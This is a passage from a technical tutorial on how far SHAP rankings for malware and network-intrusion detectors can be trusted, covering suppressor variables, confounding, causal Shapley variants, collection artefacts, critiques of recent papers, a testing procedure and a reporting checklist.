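
In another experiment, they used the same packers for benign and malicious files, and the detector's error rate stayed low. They then took malware the detector had caught and added byte sequences that were more common in benign files. These changes to the actual files made the detector miss them but did not change how the malware behaved.

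A security team might block every packed file because packing ranks first. If 100 of 10,000 incoming files are malicious, then by the vendor's percentages the rule would block 75 malicious files and up to 4,950 benign ones. The other 25 malicious files would get through, and attackers could respond by sending more unpacked malware. The rule might still help, because ordinary signature scanners recognise unpacked malware more easily. But this benefit depends on how well the scanners work, which packing's rank does not measure.

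A classifier's top features may not describe harmful behaviour even when the data are balanced so that packing no longer separates the classes. Mohammed and Zhang (2026), in *Beyond the Wrapper*, trained a neural network on six mixes of about 8,800 files each. Half of every mix was packed malware, and the share of benign files that were packed rose from zero to 100% across the mixes. They ranked features with TRUSTEE, a tool that approximates a model with a small decision tree, and inspected the top ones by hand. They judged at least 85% of these to be traces of packing, file metadata or fragments of text. TRUSTEE is a different explanation method from SHAP, but the results concern what the network had learned, so a SHAP ranking would probably contain many such features too.

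### A high rank for a feature unrelated to attacks

Unlike packing, which is associated with malware, a *suppressor variable* has no association with the label on its own. It improves prediction by cancelling noise in another feature.

Suppose a detector estimates how strongly malware is active on a computer. The number of outbound connections $C$ is the sum of an attack signal $Z$, the connections that malware makes, and user activity $A$, the connections that the user's own work generates. A separate sensor measures $A$. All three are distances from their averages, and $Z$ and $A$ are independent and Gaussian, with standard deviations of 1 and 2. The best linear model subtracts the user's share:

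$$f = C - A = (Z + A) - A = Z$$

Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, start from the same construction, with weights of 1 and −1. Because all the means are zero, the marginal SHAP values are $C$ for connections and $-A$ for activity. The average size of a Gaussian variable is about 0.80 standard deviations, and the standard deviation of $C$ is $\sqrt{1^2+2^2} = 2.24$. The mean absolute SHAP values are therefore

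$$I_C = 0.80 \times 2.24 \approx 1.78, \qquad I_A = 0.80 \times 2 \approx 1.60$$

The bar for activity is about 90% as long as the bar for connections, although a user's activity alone doesn't help predict whether the computer is under attack. A beeswarm plot would be even more misleading, because high activity always has negative SHAP values, which would make busy users look safer.

The three causal claims have different answers here:

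- Raising the activity entry by 1, with the connections entry fixed, lowers the score by 1.
- User activity doesn't make anything malicious.
- If the user really becomes busier, connections rise by the same amount as activity. The score stays the same, and so does the attack.

The high rank does reflect how much the detector depends on the activity column. Without it, the best linear estimate of the attack signal is $C/5$, which explains only 20% of the signal's variance, while the full model explains all of it. A team that dropped activity because it was "unrelated to attacks" would make the detector much worse.

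Conditional SHAP also credits activity, because once the connections are known, activity shows how many of them came from malware. The mean absolute SHAP values are 0.50 for connections and 0.36 for activity. In *Explainable AI needs formalization*, Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024) list both versions of SHAP among the methods that can credit suppressors, along with LIME and permutation importance. They conclude that a nonzero score from these methods does not show that a feature is statistically associated with the outcome, let alone that it causes it.

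A simple check is to compute the covariance between each feature and the detector's output, a method that Wilming and colleagues trace to earlier work by Haufe. The covariance is 1 for connections and 0 for activity. But checking features one at a time misses interactions, such as in the earlier detector, which flags a file if exactly one of publisher name and signature is present.

It is unclear how often suppressors distort real rankings. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) found that SHAP and several other methods assigned importance to suppressors in simulations, but it notes that the size of the problem in practice is hard to estimate and may vary between fields. Flow detectors seem likely to have suppressors, since many of their columns measure how busy a network is, which a detector needs to allow for.

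### A simulation with known causes

With real data, analysts rarely know the true causal effects and so cannot check a SHAP plot against them. Dillon and colleagues avoided this by simulating 10,000 customers who decide whether to renew a subscription. They trained an XGBoost model on eight features but withheld two others: how much each customer needs the product and how many bugs the customer runs into. Discount, advertising and bugs reported ranked highest. The SHAP values matched the true effects for only some features:

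| Feature | Pattern in the SHAP values | True effect on renewal | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bugs reported | More reports, more renewals | None | Customers who need the product more report more bugs |
| Discount | Larger discounts, fewer renewals | Small increase | Sales staff give larger discounts to customers who need the product less |
| Advertising | More advertising, more renewals | None | Advertising follows heavy use and recent upgrades, which do raise renewals |
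| Sales calls | Smaller effect than the true one | Increase | Calls lead to other interactions, which share the credit |
| Economy | Close to the true effect | Increase | The economy is independent of the other causes |

The simulation's equations show how product need, a hidden cause, can reverse the apparent effect of discounts on renewal. One extra unit of need directly adds 1.26 to the log-odds of renewal, while raising the discount from zero to its maximum of 50% adds only 0.175. Customers with the largest discounts tend to have the least need, so they renew less often even though the discount itself helps slightly.

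These patterns are still useful for prediction. If the company wants to forecast revenue, it helps to know that customers who report many bugs tend to renew. But it would be a mistake to add bugs to the product in the hope of more renewals. A security team could make a similar mistake with phishing reports. Departments that receive more phishing emails may both report more of them and suffer more break-ins, so a model could use the number of reports to predict risk. Discouraging staff from reporting would still not make anyone safer, because the phishing emails would keep arriving.

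### Double machine learning

When the confounders are measured, analysts can try to remove their influence. Dillon and colleagues use *double machine learning*, which in this example works as follows:

1. Train a model to predict advertising from the possible confounders.
2. Train another model to predict renewal from the same confounders.
3. Subtract each prediction from the actual value, and test whether the leftover part of advertising predicts the leftover part of renewal.

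In the simplest linear version, the estimated effect of a feature $T$ on an outcome $Y$ is

$$\hat\theta = \frac{\operatorname{Cov}(Y-\hat Y,\; T-\hat T)}{\operatorname{Var}(T-\hat T)}$$

where $\hat T$ and $\hat Y$ are the predictions from the confounders. If advertising follows usage but does nothing itself, what remains after removing usage is unrelated to renewal.

The method found no evidence that advertising affects renewal (p = 0.85), which is consistent with the simulation's true effect of zero. It failed for discounts, estimating a large negative effect when the true effect is slightly positive. Product need confounds discounts and renewal, and the method cannot adjust for it because it was not measured.

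Choosing which features to adjust for also requires causal knowledge. Dillon and colleagues advise against adjusting for features that the feature of interest affects, but they say adjusting is generally safer when in doubt. Adjusting when in doubt is risky for attack detection, where most features are consequences of the attack.

The connections example shows the danger. Suppose an analyst estimates the effect of user activity on the attack signal and adjusts for connections. The best prediction of $Z$ from $C$ is $0.2C$, and the best prediction of $A$ is $0.8C$. The leftover parts are

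$$Z - 0.2C = 0.8Z - 0.2A, \qquad A - 0.8C = 0.2A - 0.8Z$$

These are exact opposites, so the estimated effect is −1. Each extra unit of user activity appears to remove one unit of attack, when the true effect is zero. Connections are a *collider*, a common effect of activity and attacks, and adjusting for a collider can create an association between independent causes. For example, if a computer has many connections and its user is idle, malware is the more likely explanation.

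### Causal Shapley values

Other methods build causal knowledge into the Shapley calculation. Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Shapley Values*, start from the same $do$ notation as Janzing and colleagues but apply it to the real features, so setting one feature can change others:

$$v_x(S) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(X)\mid do(X_S=x_S)\bigr]$$

For example, suppose a detector adds 2 to the log-odds per unit of entropy and ignores whether a file is packed. Packing raises entropy, and packed files average 0.6 units above the overall mean. The explained file is packed, and its entropy is 1 unit above the mean. If only the packing is known, the expected score is 2 × 0.6 = 1.2 above average. If the entropy is known, it is 2 above average, whether or not the packing is known too. The Shapley values are

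$$\phi_{\text{packing}}=\tfrac12\bigl[(1.2-0)+(2-2)\bigr]=0.6,\qquad \phi_{\text{entropy}}=\tfrac12\bigl[(2-0)+(2-1.2)\bigr]=1.4$$

Packing gets credit for its indirect effect on the score through entropy. Marginal SHAP counts only direct effects, so it would give packing 0 and entropy 2.

The result depends on the causal graph. If packing did not affect entropy and the two were correlated only because the same build tool determined both, setting the packing would leave entropy unchanged. Packing would then get a causal Shapley value of 0. Conditional SHAP would give 0.6 and 1.4 under either graph, because it uses only the correlation.

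Heskes and colleagues illustrate the benefit of causal Shapley values with a model of bicycle rentals in which the season affects the temperature. Marginal SHAP explains a winter day and an autumn day at 13 degrees in the same way, although that temperature is warm for winter and cool for autumn. Causal Shapley values can take the season into account. They require knowing how the features affect one another, but a partial causal ordering can be enough.

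Causal Shapley values still explain the detector's output. In the connections example, user activity raises connections, and neither affects the attack signal. The values are $C - A/2$ for connections and $-A/2$ for activity, so activity still looks as if it protects against attacks.

### cc-Shapley and the real outcome

Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, designed a method that avoids crediting suppressors. The name stands for "causal context Shapley", and it measures how much a feature reveals about the real outcome $Y$, such as whether a computer is under attack:

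$$I_{do(S)}(X_i)=\mathbb{E}\bigl[Y\mid X_i,\,do(S)\bigr]-\mathbb{E}\bigl[Y\mid do(S)\bigr]$$

The method observes the feature being scored, $X_i$, as usual and sets the other features in $S$ by intervention. Setting a collider this way cuts the arrows into it, so it no longer links its causes. The method averages these differences over all groups $S$ with the usual Shapley weights.

In the connections example, activity alone reveals nothing about the attack signal. It still reveals nothing when connections are set to a fixed number, because that number no longer depends on activity or malware. Its cc-Shapley value is therefore zero. Connections get

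$$\phi_C^{cc}=\tfrac12\left[\tfrac{C}{5}+(C-A)\right]$$

The first term is what we can learn from connections alone, and the second is what we can learn from them when user activity is set to its known value. The activity data still help, but SHAP assigns all the importance to connections.

Martin and Haufe use the example of a diabetes blood test taken by a patient who was told to skip breakfast but ate anyway. Glucose depends on both diabetes and the carbohydrates eaten. Ordinary Shapley values make a large breakfast look like evidence against diabetes, because the meal explains a high glucose reading. cc-Shapley gives breakfast no importance. In a second simulation, ordinary Shapley values made a high body mass index look like evidence against diabetes, although it raised the risk in the simulated data. With cc-Shapley, it counted as evidence for diabetes, as expected.

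They also discuss do-Shapley, an earlier method that sets every feature by intervention and measures the change in the real outcome. It gives every feature zero in the breakfast example, because neither breakfast nor a glucose reading causes diabetes there. For the connections example, the mean absolute values are:

| Method | Causal knowledge required | Connections | Activity |
|---|---|---|---|
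| Marginal SHAP | None about the real world | 1.78 | 1.60 |
| Conditional SHAP | None, only the features' joint distribution | 0.50 | 0.36 |
| Causal Shapley | How the features affect one another | 1.13 | 0.80 |
| cc-Shapley | How the features and the outcome affect one another | 0.50 | 0 |
| do-Shapley | How the features and the outcome affect one another | 0 | 0 |

Only do-Shapley measures whether a feature helps cause the attack, and by that measure neither feature does. A high cc-Shapley score means that a feature is informative about attacks. Connections score high because malware produces them, so the score doesn't show that blocking connections would remove the malware.

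cc-Shapley has other costs. Its values generally don't add up to the prediction, so it gives up local accuracy. It also requires two fitted models for each feature and each group of other features, which is impractical for 80 flow features. Martin and Haufe did not test faster approximations.

The causal graph is probably the larger obstacle. cc-Shapley assumes the graph is known and there are no hidden common causes. Algorithms can infer a graph from data in special cases, such as linear relationships with non-Gaussian noise, but constructing one usually takes expert knowledge. *SoK* (2026), a review of intrusion detection based on records from individual computers, found no validated structural causal model for such records. It also found that matching interventions in a causal model to real countermeasures is still an open problem.

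### When a predictive model can recover a causal effect

Under some conditions, an ordinary predictive model can show causal effects. In the retention simulation, the SHAP values for the economy were close to its true effect because the economy was independent of the other features and the hidden causes. Dillon and colleagues note that such independence is uncommon in ordinary data but that experiments can create it.

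Cheng, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Linking Model Intervention to Causal Interpretation in Model Explanation*, give more general conditions. They change one yes/no feature from "no" to "yes" in every row, keep the others fixed, and average the change in the predicted probability. They prove that this average is nonzero exactly when the feature is a direct cause of the outcome, if:

- none of the features is a consequence of the outcome;
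- the data include all the relevant variables;
- the model has learned the true probabilities;
- the statistical dependencies in the data match the causal graph, with no effects that cancel by coincidence.

When some direct causes are hidden, the test can still find features in the data that are closely linked to them, along with some false positives. Cheng and colleagues conclude that a causal interpretation is impossible if a hidden cause has no closely linked feature in the data.

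Most attack detectors fail the first condition because their features are traces that attacks leave behind. More data or a more accurate model will not fix this. A model that predicts which servers attackers will compromise next month is a better candidate if it uses only facts recorded beforehand, such as missing patches and services exposed to the internet. These can plausibly cause a break-in.

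Hidden confounders can still bias such a model's estimates. Well-funded teams may patch their servers quickly and also monitor them closely, which would make patching look more protective than it is. Double machine learning could adjust for monitoring if someone had measured it. When confounders are unmeasured, Dillon and colleagues recommend randomised experiments or methods that exploit partly random changes. For example, an organisation could introduce a new blocking rule at randomly chosen offices first, then compare their infection rates with those of the other offices before extending the rule to them.

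## How analysts can test, use and report a ranking

A SHAP ranking can help an analyst find faults in a detector's training data, although it cannot show what causes attacks. One common fault is a data artefact, a pattern that comes from the collection method and separates malicious from benign examples in the collected data but not in deployment. A detector that learns the artefact can look almost perfect in testing, and an unexpected feature at the top of its ranking may be the first sign that it has done so.

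### From a suspicious feature to new data

*In Search of netUnicorn* (Beltiukov, Gupta and colleagues, 2023) used explanations this way on detectors of password guessing. netUnicorn is the team's platform for generating and collecting labelled network traffic. The team set up a web service that required a login, attacked it with a guessing tool called Patator, and had other machines log in normally. CICFlowMeter turned each connection into 84 features. The team trained four models (boosted trees, a random forest and two neural networks) on traffic from a university campus, then tested them on traffic from several cloud providers.

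In the first round, every model had a perfect F1 score on the campus data but scored 0.56 to 0.66 on the cloud data. The team used TRUSTEE to extract a decision tree from each model. The first test in every tree was whether a packet's time to live (TTL) was at most 63. TTL is a counter that each router lowers by one, so it partly reflects how many routers a packet has passed. SHAP and LIME both ranked TTL first for each of 100 randomly chosen flows.

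The team then found the reason in the campus network. Because the network has a flat structure, almost all the machines that generated benign traffic had the same TTL, and the models had learned to flag any flow with a different value. This also explains why most of their errors on the cloud data were false alarms.

For the second round, the team collected new data from a more varied mix of machines. Scores on the cloud data barely improved, and a new feature, the initial TCP window size in the backward direction, ranked first in the trees and in the SHAP and LIME explanations. This is how much data the server announces it can receive at the start of a connection. An overloaded server might announce a smaller window, so the team expected the feature to be weakly linked to attacks, but not to identify them almost perfectly.

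For the third round, they made the guessing tool open a new connection for each attempt, which slowed the attack, and generated more benign traffic of more kinds. The ranges below cover the four models:

| Round | Change to the data | First feature in the trees | F1, campus | F1, cloud |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Original setup | TTL | 1.00 | 0.56–0.66 |
| 2 | More varied machines | Initial backward window size | 0.97–1.00 | 0.61–0.78 |
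| 3 | Slower attack, more varied benign traffic | Average forward segment size | 0.88–0.97 | 0.92–0.95 |

The campus scores fell as the cloud scores rose, as one would expect if the early models had relied on artefacts. The third round changed both the attack and the benign traffic, so it does not show which change helped more.

Beltiukov and colleagues call the SHAP and LIME results "necessary but not sufficient" for concluding that the models had learned a shortcut. TTL would also have ranked first if it had been a genuine sign of attack, which the network's layout and the cloud test ruled out. "Necessary" is a little too strong, because a model can spread its reliance on an artefact over several correlated columns, none of which ranks first.

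Dropping the suspicious column was a poor substitute for collecting new data. When the team dropped TTL from the first dataset and retrained, cloud scores ranged from 0.55 to 0.87, and the boosted trees did worse than with TTL. Dropping the window-size column from the second dataset gave scores of 0.58 to 0.91. The remaining columns probably contained other traces of the collection setup that the models could use instead.

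When the team attacked with a different guessing tool, Hydra, the third-round models' F1 scores fell to between 0.81 and 0.87, mainly because the models missed more attacks. The earlier explanations had not revealed this weakness. Retraining on equal amounts of traffic from both tools raised the scores to between 0.91 and 0.96.

### A detector that learned where apps came from

An earlier study, *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (2020), found a similar problem in malware detection. Arp, Quiring and colleagues reviewed 30 papers from leading security conferences for ten common pitfalls. One was spurious correlation, in which a model learns artefacts instead of the intended task. They found it in 20% of the papers, and often could not tell whether it was present when researchers had not tried to explain their model.

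The Android example starts with AndroZoo, a collection of more than 11 million apps. About 80% of them come from the Google Play store, but among apps that at least ten antivirus scanners flag, about 70% come from Chinese stores. A researcher who samples without regard to origin will therefore tend to get benign apps from Google Play and malware from Chinese stores.

To measure the effect, the team combined 10,000 benign Google Play apps first with 1,000 malicious apps from Chinese stores, then with 1,000 malicious apps from Google Play. They trained a linear detector on each mix. With one established set of features, the detector caught 96.4% of the malware in the first mix but only 84.6% in the second. Accuracy fell only from 99.4% to 98.0%, because most of the apps were benign. The address play.google.com was among the five features that most strongly marked an app as benign.

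The address is good evidence that the detector had learned the apps' origin. The fall in detection is weaker evidence, because malware that gets into Google Play may be harder to recognise for other reasons.

Such an artefact can dominate a ranking. Suppose, for example, that half of the training apps are malware, and the store's address appears in 90% of the benign apps and 10% of the malware. A logistic-regression detector that uses only this feature gives log-odds of ln(0.1/0.9) = −2.2 to an app with the address and 2.2 to one without. With the training data as background, every SHAP value is −2.2 or 2.2, so the feature has a mean absolute SHAP of 2.2.

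If a team uses this detector in the store, where every app contains the address, it gives each app a 10% probability of being malicious, whatever the app does. With background data from the store, the feature's SHAP values are all zero, so the new ranking would hide the artefact that makes the detector useless there.

Arp and colleagues recommend using explanation methods to look for artefacts and deciding in advance what the detector is supposed to learn. A correlation that is spurious for one purpose can be useful for another. For example, an app's origin might reasonably help a company decide which app stores to allow, but it does not identify malicious behaviour.

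Both studies show how explanations can expose a suspicious feature, but later work shows why a ranking with no suspicious features is only weakly reassuring. Mohseni and colleagues found in 2026 that duplicating a column can halve its score, so an artefact that affects many columns may not stand out. Bhattacharjee and colleagues proved in 2025 that a model can even depend on a feature whose SHAP value is zero on every real input.

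An analyst can also test whether an explanation method would find an artefact. Sarpong and Commey describe a protocol from text classification in which researchers plant a known shortcut in the training data, confirm that the model uses it, and check whether the explanation ranks it near the top. For a flow detector, an analyst could set the same unusual TTL on most attack flows in a copy of the data.

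### Three recent rankings

Three papers from 2025 and 2026 show how much a published ranking can leave open:

| | Persistent-threat detector | Drone-network detector | Malicious-package detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Random forest | XGBoost | Neural network |
| Ranked high | Initial window sizes, flow duration | Packet drop rate, received bytes and byte rate, destination port 654 | Process operations |
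| SHAP variant | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Background data | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Explained set | Not stated | Not stated | Test set of 2,141 packages |

The first, *An explainable Recursive Feature Elimination to detect Advanced Persistent Threats*, uses the public CICIDS2017 dataset. Its top three features, in order, are the initial backward window size, flow duration and the initial forward window size. The paper concludes that these features help separate persistent, targeted attacks from normal traffic. However, it lists no class of persistent threats among the dataset's seven attack types, which include password guessing, port scans and botnet activity. At most, the ranking shows which features separate the attacks in this dataset from its benign traffic.

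The top feature also appears to be the one that Beltiukov and colleagues judged a shortcut in their own data. This is a good reason to test the detector on another network, though it doesn't prove that the feature is an artefact in CICIDS2017. The paper instead splits one dataset at random into training and test flows, so any artefact would appear in both.

The paper's headline accuracy is a poor measure of how well the model detects attacks. Only 857 of the 504,473 test flows were attacks, so a detector that never raised an alert would have been 99.83% accurate. The random forest reached 99.97% but missed 110 attacks, or about 13%. The paper's explanation is also inconsistent, because one passage names mean active time, backward packets per second and the variation in forward packet timing as strong predictors, but none of them is in the top three of its global ranking.

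Zarkadis and Douligeris (2026), in *XAI and Statistical Analysis for Reliable Intrusion Detection in the UAVIDS-2025 Dataset*, explain an XGBoost model that distinguishes normal drone traffic from four types of attack. They sensibly removed the flow ID number, which had affected feature importance in an earlier study, and dropped features so that no remaining pair had a correlation of 0.7 or more. With the eight features that remained, the model had an F1 score of about 95% on the test data.

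They mainly want to explain why the model confuses two attacks, blackholes and wormholes. They compare the distribution of each numerical feature in the two classes, find considerable overlap, and conclude that this overlap causes the errors, rather than weak training or preprocessing. The overlap makes that explanation plausible but does not prove it. Two classes can overlap completely on each feature and still be easy to separate when a model uses the features together, as with the earlier detector that flags a file if exactly one of publisher name and signature is present. Removing correlated columns could also have discarded useful information. Retraining with those columns restored would test this.

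A feature that ranks high across all classes may not help a classifier distinguish two particular classes. In their comparison, the received byte rate is among the most important features overall, but they found no significant difference in its distribution between blackholes and wormholes (p = 1.0).

The destination port needs checking too. Port 654 is the standard port for AODV, a routing protocol for wireless networks without fixed infrastructure. Blackhole and wormhole attacks interfere with routing, so the port could help identify real attacks, or it could reflect how the dataset's creators generated the traffic.

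### Does a low score mean an unstable indicator?

*eDySec* (Mehedi, Jurdak and colleagues, 2026) detects malicious packages in PyPI, the main public repository of Python software. It runs each package in an isolated environment and records its file, process and network activity during and after installation. Its best model, a neural network with 17 features, misclassified 17 of 2,141 test packages.

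Process operations, such as starting other programs, had the highest mean absolute SHAP value. Access to remote IP addresses had a relatively low value. Mehedi and colleagues interpret this to mean that such access is a less stable indicator and depends more on the circumstances in which the package runs.

This does not follow, because importance is the average size of a feature's effect, while stability is how little a result changes when something else does. Suppose a team trains a detector five times and gets these mean absolute SHAP values:

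| Feature | Five training runs | Average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.05, 0.05, 0.06, 0.05, 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| B | 0.9, 0.2, 0.7, 0.1, 0.6 | 0.50 | 0.34 |

Feature A has a tenth of B's importance but is much more stable, even relative to its average. A rare but reliable feature can also have a low score, as can one that overlaps with others.

The paper's stability figures describe how much each model's F1 score varies across five ways of selecting features, not how SHAP scores or ranks vary. Models that used only the network traces reached an F1 score of about 0.88, which gives some reason to think that network activity is informative. The low SHAP score for remote addresses may therefore partly reflect overlap with process and file activity. To test the claim about circumstances, the team would need to run the same packages in several environments and compare how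 well remote access predicts in each one that a package is malicious.

The paper also treats agreement between SHAP and LIME as evidence that the detector relies on meaningful behaviour instead of incidental correlations. Agreement can make a description of the model more credible, but it doesn't show whether the model learned meaningful behaviour. In the netUnicorn study, the two methods agreed on TTL for all 100 flows, even though TTL was an artefact.

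SHAP and LIME agree only partly. In the SHAP plot for a benign package, process and input/output operations push the score towards "benign", but in the LIME plot for a benign package they push it away. If both plots show the same package, the methods disagree about the direction of two of its main features.

The scale is also unclear. The SHAP plots start from an average output of 0.466 and end at −0.228 for the benign package and 0.841 for a malicious one. The network's final step produces a probability, which cannot be negative. If the numbers are log-odds, the two final values correspond to probabilities of 44% and 70%, which would be surprisingly close for such an accurate model. Stating which output the SHAP values explain would have made the scale clear.

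### A procedure for testing a ranking

Suppose a team uses a boosted-tree model to detect password guessing, and initial window size ranks first among its features. The team could use the following steps to find out how much it can conclude from that ranking. Numbers without a named source are invented.

1. **State the question.** "Which features matter?" is too vague to determine the settings. "Which columns make the deployed detector score last month's attacks higher than ordinary logins?" calls for marginal SHAP, a background of ordinary logins and an explained set of last month's attacks.

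2. **Fix the settings.** Save the model, the library version, the algorithm, the output scale and the exact rows in both datasets. Then check that each flow's SHAP values and the starting value add up to the deployed detector's score.

3. **Group related features.** The window sizes in the two directions could form one group, and duration, packet count and packet rate another. Report a score for each group alongside the individual ranking.

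4. **Vary the background and the training seed separately.** Drawing ten backgrounds of the same kind shows how much sampling affects the ranking of one model. Training ten models with different seeds shows whether others would rely on the same features. If window size ranks first or second with every background but anywhere from first to ninth across the ten models, the result describes the deployed model but not password-guessing detectors in general. Rank intervals add the uncertainty from the choice of explained flows.

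5. **Check individual alerts.** Examine correct alerts, false alarms and missed attacks alongside the original packets. Replace the window size with a typical benign value and run the detector again. If 40 of 50 alerts disappear, the detector depends heavily on that entry for those alerts. The errors can also support or weaken a suspicion, as when false alarms dominated in the netUnicorn test.

6. **Look for a collection artefact.** Find out which machines, tools and dates produced each class, then see how well one simple feature separates them. Arp and colleagues did this for KITSUNE, an intrusion detector that uses a set of neural networks and 115 features per packet. On one recording of a malware infection, a rule based only on the number of packets in each ten-second window caught 99.6% of malicious packets, compared with KITSUNE's 88.2%, when each wrongly flagged 0.1% of benign ones.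 Benign activity also seemed to stop when the attack began, so the recording was a poor test of a complex detector.

7. **Retrain without the feature.** Removing a feature only from the test data shows how much the current model relies on it. Retraining shows whether a new model can manage without it. Arp and colleagues compared the two for models that identify a programmer from source code, where many programmers had left the same unused code in all their files. Accuracy fell by 48% when the team removed that code only from the test files, but by just 6% and 7% for the two models after retraining. The original models relied heavily on the artefact, but useful evidence remained without it.

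8. **Test on another network or a later period.** Keep the model and its alert threshold fixed. A random split of one recording is not enough, because both parts share the same machines and collection method. If possible, change the attack tool as well, since a detector may have learned the habits of one tool. A drop in performance doesn't by itself prove that the top feature is an artefact, because other things differ between networks too.

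9. **Run a real intervention before making a causal claim.** To test whether window size affects detection, repeat the same attack against servers configured with different window sizes and compare the scores. To test whether a defence reduces break-ins, introduce it on randomly chosen servers and compare them with the rest. The first experiment could show how to evade the detector, but only the second shows whether the defence protects anyone.

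The order of the steps can save work. If the sixth step shows that all attack traffic came from one machine, the team should collect better data before spending time on rank intervals. If the ranking changes completely in the fourth step, there may be no stable top feature to investigate.

When two explanation methods disagree, Sarpong and Commey suggest first checking that they explain the same output and the same features, then comparing their value functions and backgrounds, and then measuring each method's approximation error. Only a difference that remains after these checks is a substantive disagreement. They cite a study of six methods in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, so some disagreement is normal.

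### Wording the result

The same survey lists claims that published papers have drawn from attributions without enough support. They include statements that a feature caused a prediction, that raising it by one unit would change the prediction by its attribution, and that it matters more than another for the underlying phenomenon. In security reports, similar sentences are easy to replace with ones that name the evidence. The numbers below are again invented:

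| Common sentence | Defensible rewrite |
|---|---|
| Window size is the most important sign of an attack. | Window size had the highest mean absolute SHAP value (0.8 log-odds) for this detector on 5,000 flows from March, with ordinary logins as background. |
| The flow's long duration caused the alert. | Replacing the flow's duration with the benign median lowered its score from 2.1 to −0.4, below the alert threshold of 1. |
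| Each extra second adds 1.0 to the score. | Duration contributed 1.0 to this flow's score relative to the background average. In this linear detector, each extra second adds 0.02. |
| Remote connections rank low, so they are an unreliable indicator. | Remote connections had a small average effect. Their rank stayed between 11 and 14 across ten training runs. |
| SHAP and LIME agree, so the detector has learned real attack behaviour. | SHAP and LIME both rank window size first. The detector's F1 score fell from 0.98 to 0.65 on a second network, and we are investigating an artefact. |
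| Packet rate is unimportant, so we can stop collecting it. | After retraining without packet rate, detection fell by less than one percentage point for every attack family at the same false-positive rate. |
| Blocking long flows will reduce attacks. | Long flows tend to get higher scores. We have not tested whether blocking them reduces attacks. |

The third row reuses the earlier 100-second flow, whose SHAP value of 1.0 covers the full 50-second difference from the background average.

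"Caused" can be correct in the second row, because an analyst who changes one input and reruns the detector has shown that the input affects the score. The rewrite is still better because it describes exactly what changed, and readers cannot mistake it for a claim about the attacker's behaviour.

### A reporting checklist

Sarpong and Commey propose ten things to report, which they label R1 to R10. They wrote the checklist for explanations of single predictions and offer it as a proposal, not an agreed standard. It adapts well to a global ranking. The right-hand column shows how the team with the password-guessing detector might complete it:

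| Item | What to report | Example |
|---|---|---|
| R1 | Model, training data and explained output | XGBoost trained on January–February flows; log-odds of "malicious" |
| R2 | Features, grouping and display | 80 columns in 22 groups; signed values added within groups, then absolute values averaged |
| R3 | Background data | 1,000 random ordinary logins from March |
| R4 | Value function | Marginal |
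| R5 | Algorithm or sampling method | Interventional TreeSHAP |
| R6 | Mathematical properties | SHAP values add up to the score; columns the model never uses get zero |
| R7 | Approximation, seeds and uncertainty | Exact for each background; top group ranked first with nine of ten backgrounds |
| R8 | Sanity check | A model trained on shuffled labels gave a clearly different ranking |
| R9 | Faithfulness and stability | Replacing the top group lowered scores more than replacing random groups; similar flows got similar explanations |
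| R10 | Known problems | Duration, packet count and packet rate overlap; window size may be a collection artefact |

A report of a global ranking also needs to describe the explained set, including its dates, size and share of each attack family. In the example, the team might write "5,000 flows from March, of which 40% were password guessing". Without this, readers cannot tell whether a feature ranks low because the detector rarely uses it or because the set contains few of the relevant attacks.

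R7 needs particular care. In their worked example, Sarpong and Commey explain a credit-risk model using TreeSHAP with 1,000 reference rows, and describe the calculation as exact, with no sampling error. It is exact for those 1,000 rows, but another sample from the same training data could give different SHAP values. A report should therefore include how much the values vary between reference samples, even when the algorithm is exact.

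Passing the sanity check in R8 doesn't rule out an artefact. If a model trained on shuffled labels gives almost the same ranking as the real one, the ranking probably reflects the features' distributions more than anything the model learned about attacks. But the TTL ranking in the netUnicorn study would probably have passed, because shuffling the labels breaks the link between TTL and attacks.

A completed checklist makes a ranking easier to reproduce and criticise but does not make the conclusions correct. The drone-network paper could have reported every setting and still not shown that overlapping features caused the errors.

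### Matching the evidence to the use

Different uses of a ranking need different evidence. In alert triage, an analyst must quickly decide whether one alert deserves attention, so the SHAP values for that alert matter more than the global ranking. They are easier to interpret when computed against a background of benign traffic from the same service. The analyst can use them to find a useful place to look in the packets or the file, but should not set the alert's priority from them alone, because a false alarm can have a familiar-looking explanation and a detector can be right for an unfamiliar reason.

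Auditors check what a detector relies on and whether that reliance is acceptable. The global ranking gives them a useful list of leads, especially with marginal SHAP, grouped features and separate results for each attack family. An identifier, timestamp, address or network setting near the top deserves investigation first. Auditors still need to test the detector on data from other sources, because a ranking can look acceptable even when the detector relies on an artefact spread over many columns.

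A decision to remove features needs evidence from a detector retrained without them. Neither the theorem on removing features nor a low rank guarantees how that detector will perform. In a better test, Mehedi and colleagues used an automated machine-learning tool to choose 17 of their 36 features, then trained the network on those alone. It reached 99% accuracy, the same as with three other selections of between 19 and 30 features. Comparing it with the same network trained on all 36 features would show more directly how the removal affected performance. A security team would also want results for each type of attack and on later data.

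Choosing a defence requires the strongest evidence, because its effect depends on how real attackers and systems respond. A ranking can suggest what to test. For example, if long flows rank high, the team could investigate why attacks last longer and whether a time limit would interrupt them. But with a limit in place, attackers might split one long connection into several short ones, and legitimate backups might fail. A trial on randomly chosen servers would measure the reduction in attacks and the disruption to legitimate users.
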